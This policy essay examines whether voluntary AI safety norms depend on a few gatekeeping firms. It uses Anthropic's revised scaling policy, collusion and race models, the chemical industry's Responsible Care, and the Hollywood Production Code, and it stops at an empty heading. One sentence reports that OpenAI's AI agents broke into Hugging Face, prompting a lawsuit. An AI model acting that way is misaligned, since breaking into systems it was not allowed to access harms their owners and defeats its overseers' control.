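# How private AI safety norms depend on concentrated markets, and what happens when the concentration ends

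## Private AI safety norms and the companies able to enforce them

A private safety norm is a safety rule that companies adopt and apply without being legally required to. Companies that build and distribute AI have many such rules. Some limit what a developer will build or release, others limit what customers may do with the product, and a few are pledges that rival developers make together. How much a rule matters depends largely on what happens to a company that breaks it.

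A well-known example comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models and a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable AI models. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research center GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which it announced on February 24, 2026 and called a "voluntary framework". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

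The visible penalty was criticism. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now put no value on any lab's safety promises. But Anthropic had written the rule and kept the right to rewrite it, and by the end of May it had issued three more versions. By contrast, if a software company breaks Apple's review rules for iPhone apps, Apple can remove the app from its store, and the company loses its ordinary way of reaching iPhone owners.

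Apple is a gatekeeper in this example, meaning a firm that controls a chokepoint and can refuse access to those who break a rule. A chokepoint is a good or service that producers need to reach their market and that few firms supply. The contrast between the two cases suggests that private safety norms bind mainly where a few firms control something everyone needs. If so, a norm should weaken when producers find an alternative route, which is a way to reach customers without going through the gatekeepers that enforce the norm.

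### Kinds of norm, and what makes them bind

Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are limits that labs place on themselves, as is a decision to withhold a finished model from the public. The lab chooses the danger thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, so an outsider who thinks it has cheated usually has nobody to complain to.

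A lab has more power over its customers. It sets an acceptable use policy, the contract terms that define what a customer may not do with a service or model, and it can close the account of anyone who violates them. Closing an account matters less if another company will sell the customer the same thing.

Agreements between labs are rarer. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, promising internal controls on their models and independent audits. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the document as a path toward a standard of self-regulation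 in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The Authority is a private organization, but US law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, so expulsion ends a firm's business. A testing body that labs could leave at will would not have that power over them.

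Several forces might keep a company to its word. The most obvious is reputation, because a company that breaks its word can lose the trust of customers, staff and investors. Outsiders can't easily measure how strong this force is. Anthropic drew much criticism in February 2026 and by September had a prospectus for a public share sale, which suggests the damage was bearable, though nobody knows how the company would have done if it had kept the pledge.

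Rivals can also retaliate against a firm that drops its restraint by dropping their own. This threat deters a company that benefits from the others' caution, and game theorists have explained why it deters better when there are few firms. But retaliation can also spread a breach to other firms. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous blog post critical of the industry, points to a clause in OpenAI's framework that allows the company to lower its safety standards if a rival ships first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

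A gatekeeper's refusal needs neither public anger nor a competitor's response. The gatekeeper withholds a service, and the offender cannot sell.

Private lawsuits work more slowly. Duball reports that OpenAI faced a class action in California after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private certifiers, authorized and overseen by government, examine labs that volunteer. Certified labs would be protected from suits for damages over their customers' misuse, an incentive that would attract only labs that expect to be sued.

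Law is the remaining force, and it can make voluntary promises enforceable. GovAI notes that the labs' frameworks served as a foundation for California's frontier AI law (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish. The group thinks this may have broken SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, says that US Federal Trade Commission investigators could likewise use a company's voluntary safety statements as evidence in a consumer protection case.

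Legal exposure can also discourage a company from policing anything, because a company that screens content may face more liability than one that doesn't. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes two cases involving early online services. In 1991 a court excused CompuServe from liability for a defamatory newsletter because it wrongly believed the company could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter liability of a publisher for a user's post because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the next year.

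### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

The legal theory of gatekeepers goes back to *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), an article about accountants, lawyers and other people whose help wrongdoers need. *Gatekeepers* asks when the law should hold such people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. For example, an accountant who refuses to certify false accounts can keep a dishonest company from selling its shares. The authorities do not have to catch the fraud in progress, because it cannot go ahead without the accountant's signature.

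Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such a duty, which Zittrain quotes in full:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
- Gatekeepers have too little private reason to act without a legal duty.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

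The phrase "market alternatives" connects the theory to concentration. If a city has a hundred accountants and ninety-nine are honest, a dishonest client can go to the hundredth, and the other refusals only delay him. The same client would find no one to help him in a city with only three accountants, all of them honest.

Kraakman was writing about duties that the law imposes. A private norm creates no legal duty, so the gatekeeper must have its own reasons to refuse paying customers. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they can prevent. That is often doubtful in AI, because a cloud company earns more when a customer trains a larger model, whatever the model is for.

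Kraakman also distinguished the ways a third party can intervene. A bouncer turns people away on a simple test, as a payment network does when it bars a whole category of merchant. A chaperone watches a client over a long relationship and influences its conduct. A lab that monitors how a business uses its model is close to a chaperone. A whistleblower reports to the authorities. A chaperone catches subtler misconduct than a bouncer does, but has to know a great deal about the client.

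Enforcing rules through a gatekeeper can stop working when the gatekeeper disappears, as happened with file sharing. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain judged that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because newer networks often had no central service that anyone could shut down or blame.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that lawmakers can rarely show that gatekeeper liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than liability for the wrongdoers themselves. This objection has less force against a voluntary refusal, which costs the state nothing. *Beyond Gatekeeping* (Thompson, 2015) argues that gatekeeper theory considers only whether an intermediary can stop a harm and neglects the reasons for the intermediary's decisions. For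 private norms, the second objection is more serious, because the gatekeeper often writes the rule it enforces and the people it shuts out may have no appeal.

### Who could refuse whom in AI

An AI product depends on several kinds of companies to reach paying users, and at each stage a company can refuse to take part. Chip designers sell processors to cloud companies, which rent out machines by the hour. Labs train models on those machines and sell access to them. Hosting sites distribute models that anyone may download, app stores distribute software built on models, and payment networks process the payments.

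| Layer | Examples | Whom they could refuse | Possible alternative route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD | Cloud companies and labs buying processors | Another designer, or resellers |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Labs and businesses renting machines | A data center of one's own, or a provider abroad |
| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Businesses and individuals using a model through an account | A rival lab, or a downloadable model |
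| Hosting sites | Hugging Face, GitHub | People publishing or downloading models | Another site, or direct file sharing |
| App stores | Apple, Google | Makers of phone apps | The web, or another store |
| Payments | Visa, Mastercard | Merchants taking cards, through the merchants' banks | Bank transfer or cryptocurrency |

A company's power to refuse customers is of little use if it cannot tell when a customer has broken a rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies can learn about their customers. Billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to show whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power the job has used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data went into the model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A cloud company could therefore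 enforce a rule against very large training runs by unapproved customers much more easily than a rule against training without adequate testing. The paper proposes legal obligations for cloud companies, but the same limits apply to a company acting on its own initiative.

Some companies are vertically integrated, meaning they own successive stages of a business. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, develops models and operates an app store. It can refuse to serve outsiders at any of these points but has little reason to refuse itself. Integration and partnerships also conceal dependence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that several competing models may rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so a market with many products can still have a chokepoint.

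Open weights, which are model parameters published for download, make private safety norms harder to enforce because anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of controlling AI models in use and found that fifteen already had commercial technology in production, but only where the company running the model cooperated and the user had low to medium capabilities. A person who retrains a downloaded model can remove the controls built into it. Controls on the platform where the model runs may survive, which would leave the cloud company some power over a user whose model is too large to run at home.

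### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The simplest measure adds up the shares of the largest firms. Economists and antitrust agencies also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each firm's percentage share and adds the squares, so that large firms count for more. Take an imaginary cloud market in which four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

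HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten firms of equal size score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. If the two smallest companies merged, the index would rise to 3,400. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

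The index describes sales in one market at one time. A free downloadable model that takes few paying customers from the leading labs will hardly change the index, but any customer those labs refuse can start using the model the same day. Whether customers have a usable alternative can therefore matter more than the index score when judging whether a norm will hold.

### When refusing together becomes illegal

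US law gives a gatekeeper considerable freedom to refuse a customer on its own, but much less freedom to agree with other gatekeepers to refuse one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains someone's trade a little, so courts read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

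Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without weighing their justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. The plaintiff must first show harm, often by proving that the defendants have market power. The defendants then offer a justification, and the plaintiff may reply that a milder restriction could have achieved the same benefit.

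Suppose three labs separately decide not to serve companies that build surveillance tools. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply, because the labs have made no agreement. If they agree on the policy together, they could be sued for organizing a boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, good intentions may not protect them, because courts count only benefits to competition, and the Supreme Court has rejected the defense that competition is itself unsafe. The market power that would make their joint refusal effective would also strengthen the plaintiff's case.

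Ball warns that even sharing safety research may violate antitrust law if labs do it directly, and suggests that they work through a government or private intermediary. Congress could also pass a statute exempting a defined kind of cooperation from antitrust liability.

### Three explanations for why norms hold

Scholars of social media have made a similar argument about concentration. In *Moderating Monopolies*, Guggenberger (2023) argues that the structure of the industry determines in advance how platforms moderate what people post, and that having a handful of companies govern online speech creates a monoculture prone to systemic failure. Marciniak sees the greatest danger to human rights where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can obtain an effective review. The first two conditions also give a gatekeeper its power to enforce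 a safety rule, so the same concentration may entrench bad rules as well as support good ones.

A rival explanation is that norms rest mainly on reputation and conviction. In its favor, the leading labs published their first safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024 without any gatekeeper demanding them, and many people at these companies plainly believe the technology is dangerous. Conviction explains well why a lab adopts a norm, but less well why Anthropic retreated in 2026, when it cited its competitors and still said it had the same concerns. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

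Others would say that companies regulate themselves mainly to keep the government from doing it. Duball calls the Joint Commitment a stopgap for federal legislation, which is consistent with that view. But federal legislation was a weak threat when the commitment was signed, because the president who hosted the signing opposed it and Congress was at an impasse. State laws and lawsuits were more credible threats.

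The three explanations predict different outcomes when a route around the gatekeepers opens while public opinion and the law stay roughly the same. A norm that depends on gatekeepers should then decay, while one that depends on conviction or fear of legislation should survive. Real cases seldom separate these causes so clearly. When a court breaks up a group of gatekeepers, for example, it changes the law and the market at once. Reputation may also work better in a concentrated market, since journalists and customers can watch six companies more easily than six hundred, so a norm that disappears after new firms arrive may have done so because nobody was watching them.

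## Why a few firms can hold a norm that many cannot

Rivals can sometimes maintain a shared restraint without a contract or an outside enforcer. Economists have studied this mainly in pricing, where a few companies may all charge high prices for years although any of them could win customers by undercutting the rest. They call this tacit collusion, and it requires no communication. A safety norm among AI labs has a similar structure. All the labs may gain if each takes a costly precaution, since an accident at one could turn customers and lawmakers against the others, but any single lab could get ahead by skipping the precaution.

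### Firms that police each other

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues worked out how much firms must care about the future for such a restraint to last. Suppose N equal firms share a profit of π in every period while they all keep to a norm. A firm that breaks the norm takes the whole π once. The others then drop the norm too, and competition eliminates the extra profit for good.

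The temptation to defect depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. At δ = 0.9, a firm values next period's dollar at 90 cents and a dollar in the period after that at 81 cents. A firm that keeps to the norm earns π/N in every period, and the whole stream is worth (π/N) / (1 − δ) today. Loyalty pays if this is at least as much as the single prize for defecting:

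(π/N) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, four need at least 0.75 and ten need at least 0.9. The threshold rises because each firm in a larger group has a smaller share to lose and more of its rivals' customers to capture.

Having many firms does little by itself to prevent them from holding a norm. If firms discount the future only because money earns interest, ten of them could hold a norm at any interest rate up to about 11 percent per period, a condition that is easy to meet when a period is a month. The number of firms matters more when something else already makes the norm hard to hold. For example, if four firms need four periods to notice and answer a breach, the minimum discount factor needed to hold the norm rises from 0.75 to 0.93.

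Unequal shares also make a norm harder to hold, because a firm will comply only if its discount factor is at least one minus its share of the profit. In the imaginary cloud market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the largest firm needs a discount factor of only 0.6, while the smallest needs 0.9 and is likely to defect first. A norm can therefore be fragile even in a highly concentrated market. Ivaldi and colleagues add that unequal shares usually reflect differences in cost or quality, and that a firm with a real advantage has less to fear from retaliation. This may make a leading lab hard to discipline.

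The model fits AI badly in two respects. First, defection may be hard to see. Labs can observe each other's prices and public releases, but they cannot easily tell whether a rival cut short a safety test. Sellers who cannot observe each other's prices can start a temporary price war whenever their own sales collapse, accepting that the cause will sometimes be bad luck rather than a rival's price cut. A skipped test is harder to detect this way because it affects rivals' sales much less than a price cut does.

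The other misfit is that a decisive lead may leave no later round in which to punish defection. Ivaldi and colleagues considered two firms that face a chance ρ in each period that a drastic innovation drives one of them out of the market. The minimum discount factor for cooperation is then 1 / (2(1 − ρ)). It is 0.71 when ρ is 30 percent and reaches 1 when ρ is 50 percent, at which point no firm that discounts the future at all will cooperate. With four firms, it reaches 1 when ρ is 25 percent. Breakthroughs arrive by luck in this model, but a lab that skips precautions may also raise its own chance of one, which would make defection more tempting still. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) similarly concludes that repetition sustains cooperation only among patient players who meet endlessly and can observe each other's actions, and that AI development does not meet these conditions.

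Retaliation over safety also has a drawback that a price war lacks. Customers benefit from a price war while it lasts, but a lab that responds to a rival's recklessness by dropping its own precautions increases the danger to everyone, including itself. A threat that the other labs would rather not carry out may not deter anyone.

### Firms that depend on a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper removes the need for producers to watch and punish each other. Let V be a producer's total revenue, c the cost of complying with the norm, p the chance that the gatekeeper detects a breach, and s the share of revenue that the producer loses when the gatekeeper shuts it out. Compliance pays if

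c < p × s × V

Suppose a producer has revenue of 100, would spend 20 on compliance, and faces a 90 percent chance of detection if it breaks the norm. If exclusion costs it 70 percent of its revenue, its expected loss from a breach is 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63, so it complies. If exclusion costs it only 20 percent, the expected loss is 18, and it is better off breaking the norm. Compliance becomes the better choice once exclusion would cost more than about 22 percent of revenue. A gatekeeper that controls a large share of a producer's revenue can also enforce the norm with weaker detection. When exclusion costs 70 percent of revenue, compliance pays as long as the chance of detection is above about 29 percent.

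The share s is smaller than the gatekeeper's share of the market if customers will follow the producer elsewhere. Suppose 70 percent of a producer's sales pass through one app store, but five in seven of those customers would switch to the web version. Exclusion costs the producer 20 percent of its revenue, too little to make it comply. The Hollywood studios had more power over film producers while the studios' own theaters collected much of the country's box-office revenue.

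So far we have assumed that the gatekeeper refuses offenders automatically, even though it loses fees by doing so. Suppose unsafe products bring the gatekeepers in a market a total of 12 in fees but do them 30 in damage by alarming customers and provoking lawmakers. If the market has only one gatekeeper, it gives up 12 in fees by refusing these products and avoids 30 in damage.

If the same market is split equally among three gatekeepers, one that refuses alone gives up 4 in fees. It prevents at most a third of the damage, or 10, and receives only a third of that saving, about 3.3. Refusal no longer pays, even if no customers follow the products to another gatekeeper. If customers do follow, the damage hardly falls. With two gatekeepers, refusing alone would still barely pay, saving the firm 7.5 for 6 in lost fees.

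This arithmetic assumes that the damage falls on all gatekeepers alike. Some of the benefit of strictness may go to the strict firm alone, as when parents choose an app store because it screens what children can download. Competition then gives a gatekeeper a reason to be stricter. Where the benefit is shared, the three gatekeepers would still gain by refusing together, since each would avoid 10 in damage and lose 4 in fees. But they would have to police each other, and an explicit agreement could bring an antitrust suit for boycott.

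The two models are therefore compatible. Thousands of producers, too many to police each other, can all follow a norm if a few gatekeepers enforce it and make sure the other gatekeepers do too.

### A race in which nobody enforces anything

Concentration might reduce danger even without punishment or gatekeepers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's precaution level is the probability that its AI works safely; otherwise there is a disaster.

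A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The higher the parameter μ, the more the race depends on skill rather than on skimping on safety. Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would want to change its own choice if the others kept theirs.

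If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster among N teams is 1 − μ/(eN), or zero when μ is at least eN. The other two cases have longer formulas. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the probabilities are:

| What teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In every row, more teams mean more danger. At these values, more knowledge never makes the race safer, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

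As an exception, extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams gamble with safety here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting them up would help only in very specific circumstances.

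The result on information is compatible with the first model, in which firms must see a breach before they can punish it, because the two models concern different information. Firms need to know about a rival's conduct to police it, but knowing about its capability provokes a race. Labs cannot always reveal their conduct without revealing their capability, because publishing the results of a test for dangerous capabilities also shows rivals how strong the AI model is.

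*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. In another model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same total resources among more firms leads to a larger share being used for speed.

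All these results depend on assumptions about what firms want and know, and those in the 2013 model are especially simple. It assumes a single race with one prize, in which every precaution slows a team down. But labs release one AI model after another, and a safer product may sell better.

### Responsible Care, a norm without sanctions

The chemical industry offers evidence from actual conduct. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, created a program called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

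Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste but did not say by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members said it relied on persuasion without force. It could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and antitrust law limited its other penalties.

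King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program polluted less. They used the toxic release reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Of the firms, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

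Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the program began. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Afterwards they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main comparison more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, a method that relies only on firms that joined or left. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that membership had not helped than that it had slowed improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

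Their explanation is opportunism. A company with a poor record could join and look like everyone else, because outsiders saw only that it was a member. In the gatekeeper model, both p and s were close to zero, because nobody was checking and a chemical company did not need the association to sell its products. There were also far too many members for mutual punishment to work easily. If 130 equal firms had tried to hold a norm by threatening to abandon it, each would have needed a discount factor above 0.99.

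The measurements leave some doubt, because members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, and the study did not cover worker accidents or emergency planning, which the codes also addressed. A study of one industry also cannot separate the effect of having many firms from the effect of having no penalties. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which an earlier scholar had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition. It also had a federal regulator that could shut down a plant, and in one case did so after receiving the Institute's assessment.

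The chemical industry's next steps suggest that penalties matter even when there are still many firms. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the association responded to the study by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members. Later research found that members were more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. King, who took part in that research, says only that the changes seem to have helped.

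### Does concentration make AI safer?

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) sets out the case that market concentration might help safety. Foundation models are large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. Training one of the best is very expensive and serving another customer is cheap, so the market for the best models tends toward a monopoly or a small group of firms. Such firms may "internalize" safety risks, meaning that they bear more of the harm their products cause and so have more reason to prevent it. If an accident scared customers away from AI, a firm with half the market would bear about half the loss, while a firm with one percent would bear only about one percent of it. Less competition also means less pressure to release a model early, and outsiders can monitor a few developers more easily than many.

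But Vipra and Korinek also describe how concentration could make AI more dangerous. Monopoly profits would pay for larger models, and a dominant firm could press suppliers of chips and computing power for better terms, so dangerous capabilities might arrive sooner. Rich firms can also lobby to weaken the rules that apply to them. And if much of the economy runs on one model, a single flaw can appear in many places at once.

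Narechania and Sitaraman are more hostile to concentration in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They estimate from press reports that Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI graphics chips, and they find that three companies dominate cloud computing. Firms this dominant can overcharge, favor their own products or refuse to supply a competitor. They also escape the pressure that normally forces companies to improve quality. For example, a company that sells the only good software for diagnosing a certain cancer could spend less on making it accurate, because hospitals have no good alternative. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that bias and weak privacy protection may partly result from a lack of competition.

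The two papers disagree less if we separate harm to customers from harm to other people. Customers who notice that a diagnosis is wrong or that a chatbot leaks their data can switch to a better product, so competition should help. The risk that a model might help a stranger make a weapon gives them much less reason to switch, so competition gives firms little reward for preventing that kind of harm. A concentrated market may do better if its firms fear the consequences for themselves.

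A newer reply, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), modeled one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally led the product makers to invest more in safety than would have maximized the industry's total profit. The model provider could invest too little because it wasn't fully paid for the benefits its investment brought to others. This result counts against the idea that competition always erodes safety. It also casts doubt on relying on the sole model provider for safety, though a subsidy or a legal duty might correct its incentives.

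Another objection is that a dominant firm can drop a norm whenever it likes. In the first model, a lone firm needs no patience to keep a profitable restraint, since it has no rivals to steal customers from. But if the restraint becomes unprofitable, no competitor can punish the firm for abandoning it, and dissatisfied customers cannot leave. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment in 2026 while it still had competitors, and a monopolist would have even less to fear. Merging all the labs would also leave some reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into the contest for first place, impatience, and the hazard that a firm imposes on others. A merger would end the contest, but the merged firm could still be impatient and endanger the public.

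Vipra and Korinek propose that governments regulate leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with binding safety standards, while making sure new firms can enter. A monopolist could not then drop the standards at will, but the standards would no longer be a private norm. Easier entry would also make private enforcement harder. When Ivaldi and colleagues added a 50 percent chance in each period that a newcomer would arrive and compete away the profit, the threshold for two firms rose from 0.5 to 0.67.

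Narechania and Sitaraman likewise want rules in place before abuses occur, including duties to serve customers without discrimination. They see some use for chokepoints, and suggest that legal liability could push cloud companies and model developers to screen their users. But the two proposals conflict. A strict duty to serve everyone would stop a cloud company from denying computing power to a rival, but it would also stop the company from turning away a reckless customer, unless the law allowed refusals for unsafe conduct.

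## Film: the Production Code and the studios' theaters, 1930 to 1968

The Motion Picture Production Code was a set of moral rules that the main Hollywood companies adopted in 1930 and replaced with age ratings in 1968. It covered subjects including crime, sex and religion, and its first principle was that no picture should "lower the moral standards of those who see it". No law required the companies to adopt it. Its supporters believed that films could corrupt audiences, especially children, and that the Code protected the public from this harm.

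The Code is an unusual test of whether private norms depend on gatekeepers, because the companies that enforced it owned the country's most profitable theaters until the late 1940s, when they lost the theaters in an antitrust case.

### A code without a penalty

Eight companies dominated American film in the 1930s. Paramount, Warner Brothers, Fox, RKO and Loew's, the parent of MGM, made films, distributed them and owned large chains of theaters. Columbia, Universal and United Artists had no comparable chains. The industry's trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, had hired a former postmaster general, Will Hays, to keep the government out of the business.

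The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that film censorship was constitutional, and seven states and many cities had boards that could cut or ban films. More than 60 percent of domestic sales came from places with such boards, according to Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. Cuts became more damaging when sound arrived in the late 1920s, because editing a finished print could put the dialogue out of sync with the picture. Studios would save money by applying a common standard before release. Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted one with the encouragement of Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher of film trade papers, and the association published its version in March 1930.

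Enforcement was weak. Studios did not have to show their scripts to the association's Studio Relations Committee. If the committee objected to a finished film, a jury of production heads from the member companies made the final decision. Koppes, in *Show Stoppers*, points out that each juror knew he might soon need his colleagues' votes for a film of his own, and the jury usually sided with the studio.

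By October 1930 Warner Brothers was not submitting scripts or prints for review. The association made script review compulsory in September 1931 and banned new gangster films. Several studios then turned to films about sex. MGM planned *Red-Headed Woman*, a comedy whose heroine rises through a series of affairs and ends up rich and unpunished. Jason Joy, who ran the committee, feared that other studios would try to outdo it. Paramount gave up its conservative policy when a new head of production decided to be "as daring as possible". In September 1932 Joy counted 111 pictures in production and warned that 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex.

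Koppes sees this as a typical cartel problem. The studios would all benefit if public anger died down, but each could sell more tickets by being a little more daring than the rest. They also badly needed the money, and a studio that might not survive the year had little reason to protect the industry's future profits. Weekly attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, Warner Brothers lost $14 million in 1932, and RKO and Paramount went bankrupt.

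Maltby disputes the familiar story that the studios ignored the Code until 1934. In his account, films mostly became tamer and censors demanded 30 to 50 percent fewer cuts because of the Code, but public standards tightened faster than the studios' own. The early Code therefore partly failed. Joy could often persuade a studio to change a scene, but he could not stop it from making a profitable film that embarrassed the whole industry.

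The same few companies controlled the leading theaters before and after 1934. This concentration gave them the power to enforce a rule, but until 1934 they had not agreed to use that power against each other.

### What changed in 1934

Two outside threats led the companies to agree. One was federal regulation. By the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organizations had called for it, and the Roosevelt administration soon showed that it was willing to intervene in business. Federal rules might have covered not only the content of films but also block booking, in which a company made a theater take a whole package of films to get the ones it wanted. Independent theater owners resented block booking and told local critics that it forced them to show indecent pictures. Giving up more control over content would hurt the companies much less than changing how they sold films.

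The other threat was a Catholic boycott. In April 1934 a committee of bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. Philadelphia's cardinal told Catholics to avoid film theaters altogether. Maltby cites reports that receipts there fell by 40 percent, while Koppes puts the loss at 15 to 20 percent in neighborhood theaters. Philadelphia was chosen because Warner Brothers, the last major company holding out against strict enforcement, owned many theaters there.

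People inside the industry had helped organize this pressure. Joseph Breen, a Catholic who worked for Hays, planned the campaign with Quigley and a group of clergy, and then sent the studio heads almost daily bulletins about how serious it was becoming. Maltby argues that Hays used the campaign to get the enforcement he wanted without confronting his employers.

On June 13, 1934, the association's board turned the Studio Relations Committee into the Production Code Administration (PCA), with Breen in charge. The PCA reviewed scripts and finished films, and issued a certificate, usually called the seal, to each film it approved. The member companies agreed not to distribute films without the seal. The board also abolished the producers' jury and heard appeals itself in New York. Its members ran the parent companies and had to consider debts, theaters and politics, so they were less sympathetic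 to filmmakers' complaints than fellow producers had been. Koppes found that studios seldom appealed and rarely won.

In July the board added a $25,000 fine for breaking the agreement, as the bishops had asked. Maltby calls the fine "window dressing". The association never tried to collect it, and doing so would probably have violated antitrust law.

Early review also made it cheaper for studios to follow the Code. The PCA commented on scripts within 72 hours, when a studio could still fix a problem by rewriting a page, and it warned producers what British or American censors were likely to cut. Breen's letters were only advice until a film was finished, though they could sound like orders. His only formal power was to refuse the seal. Studios often left material in their scripts that they expected to give up in bargaining.

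### Why studios needed the seal

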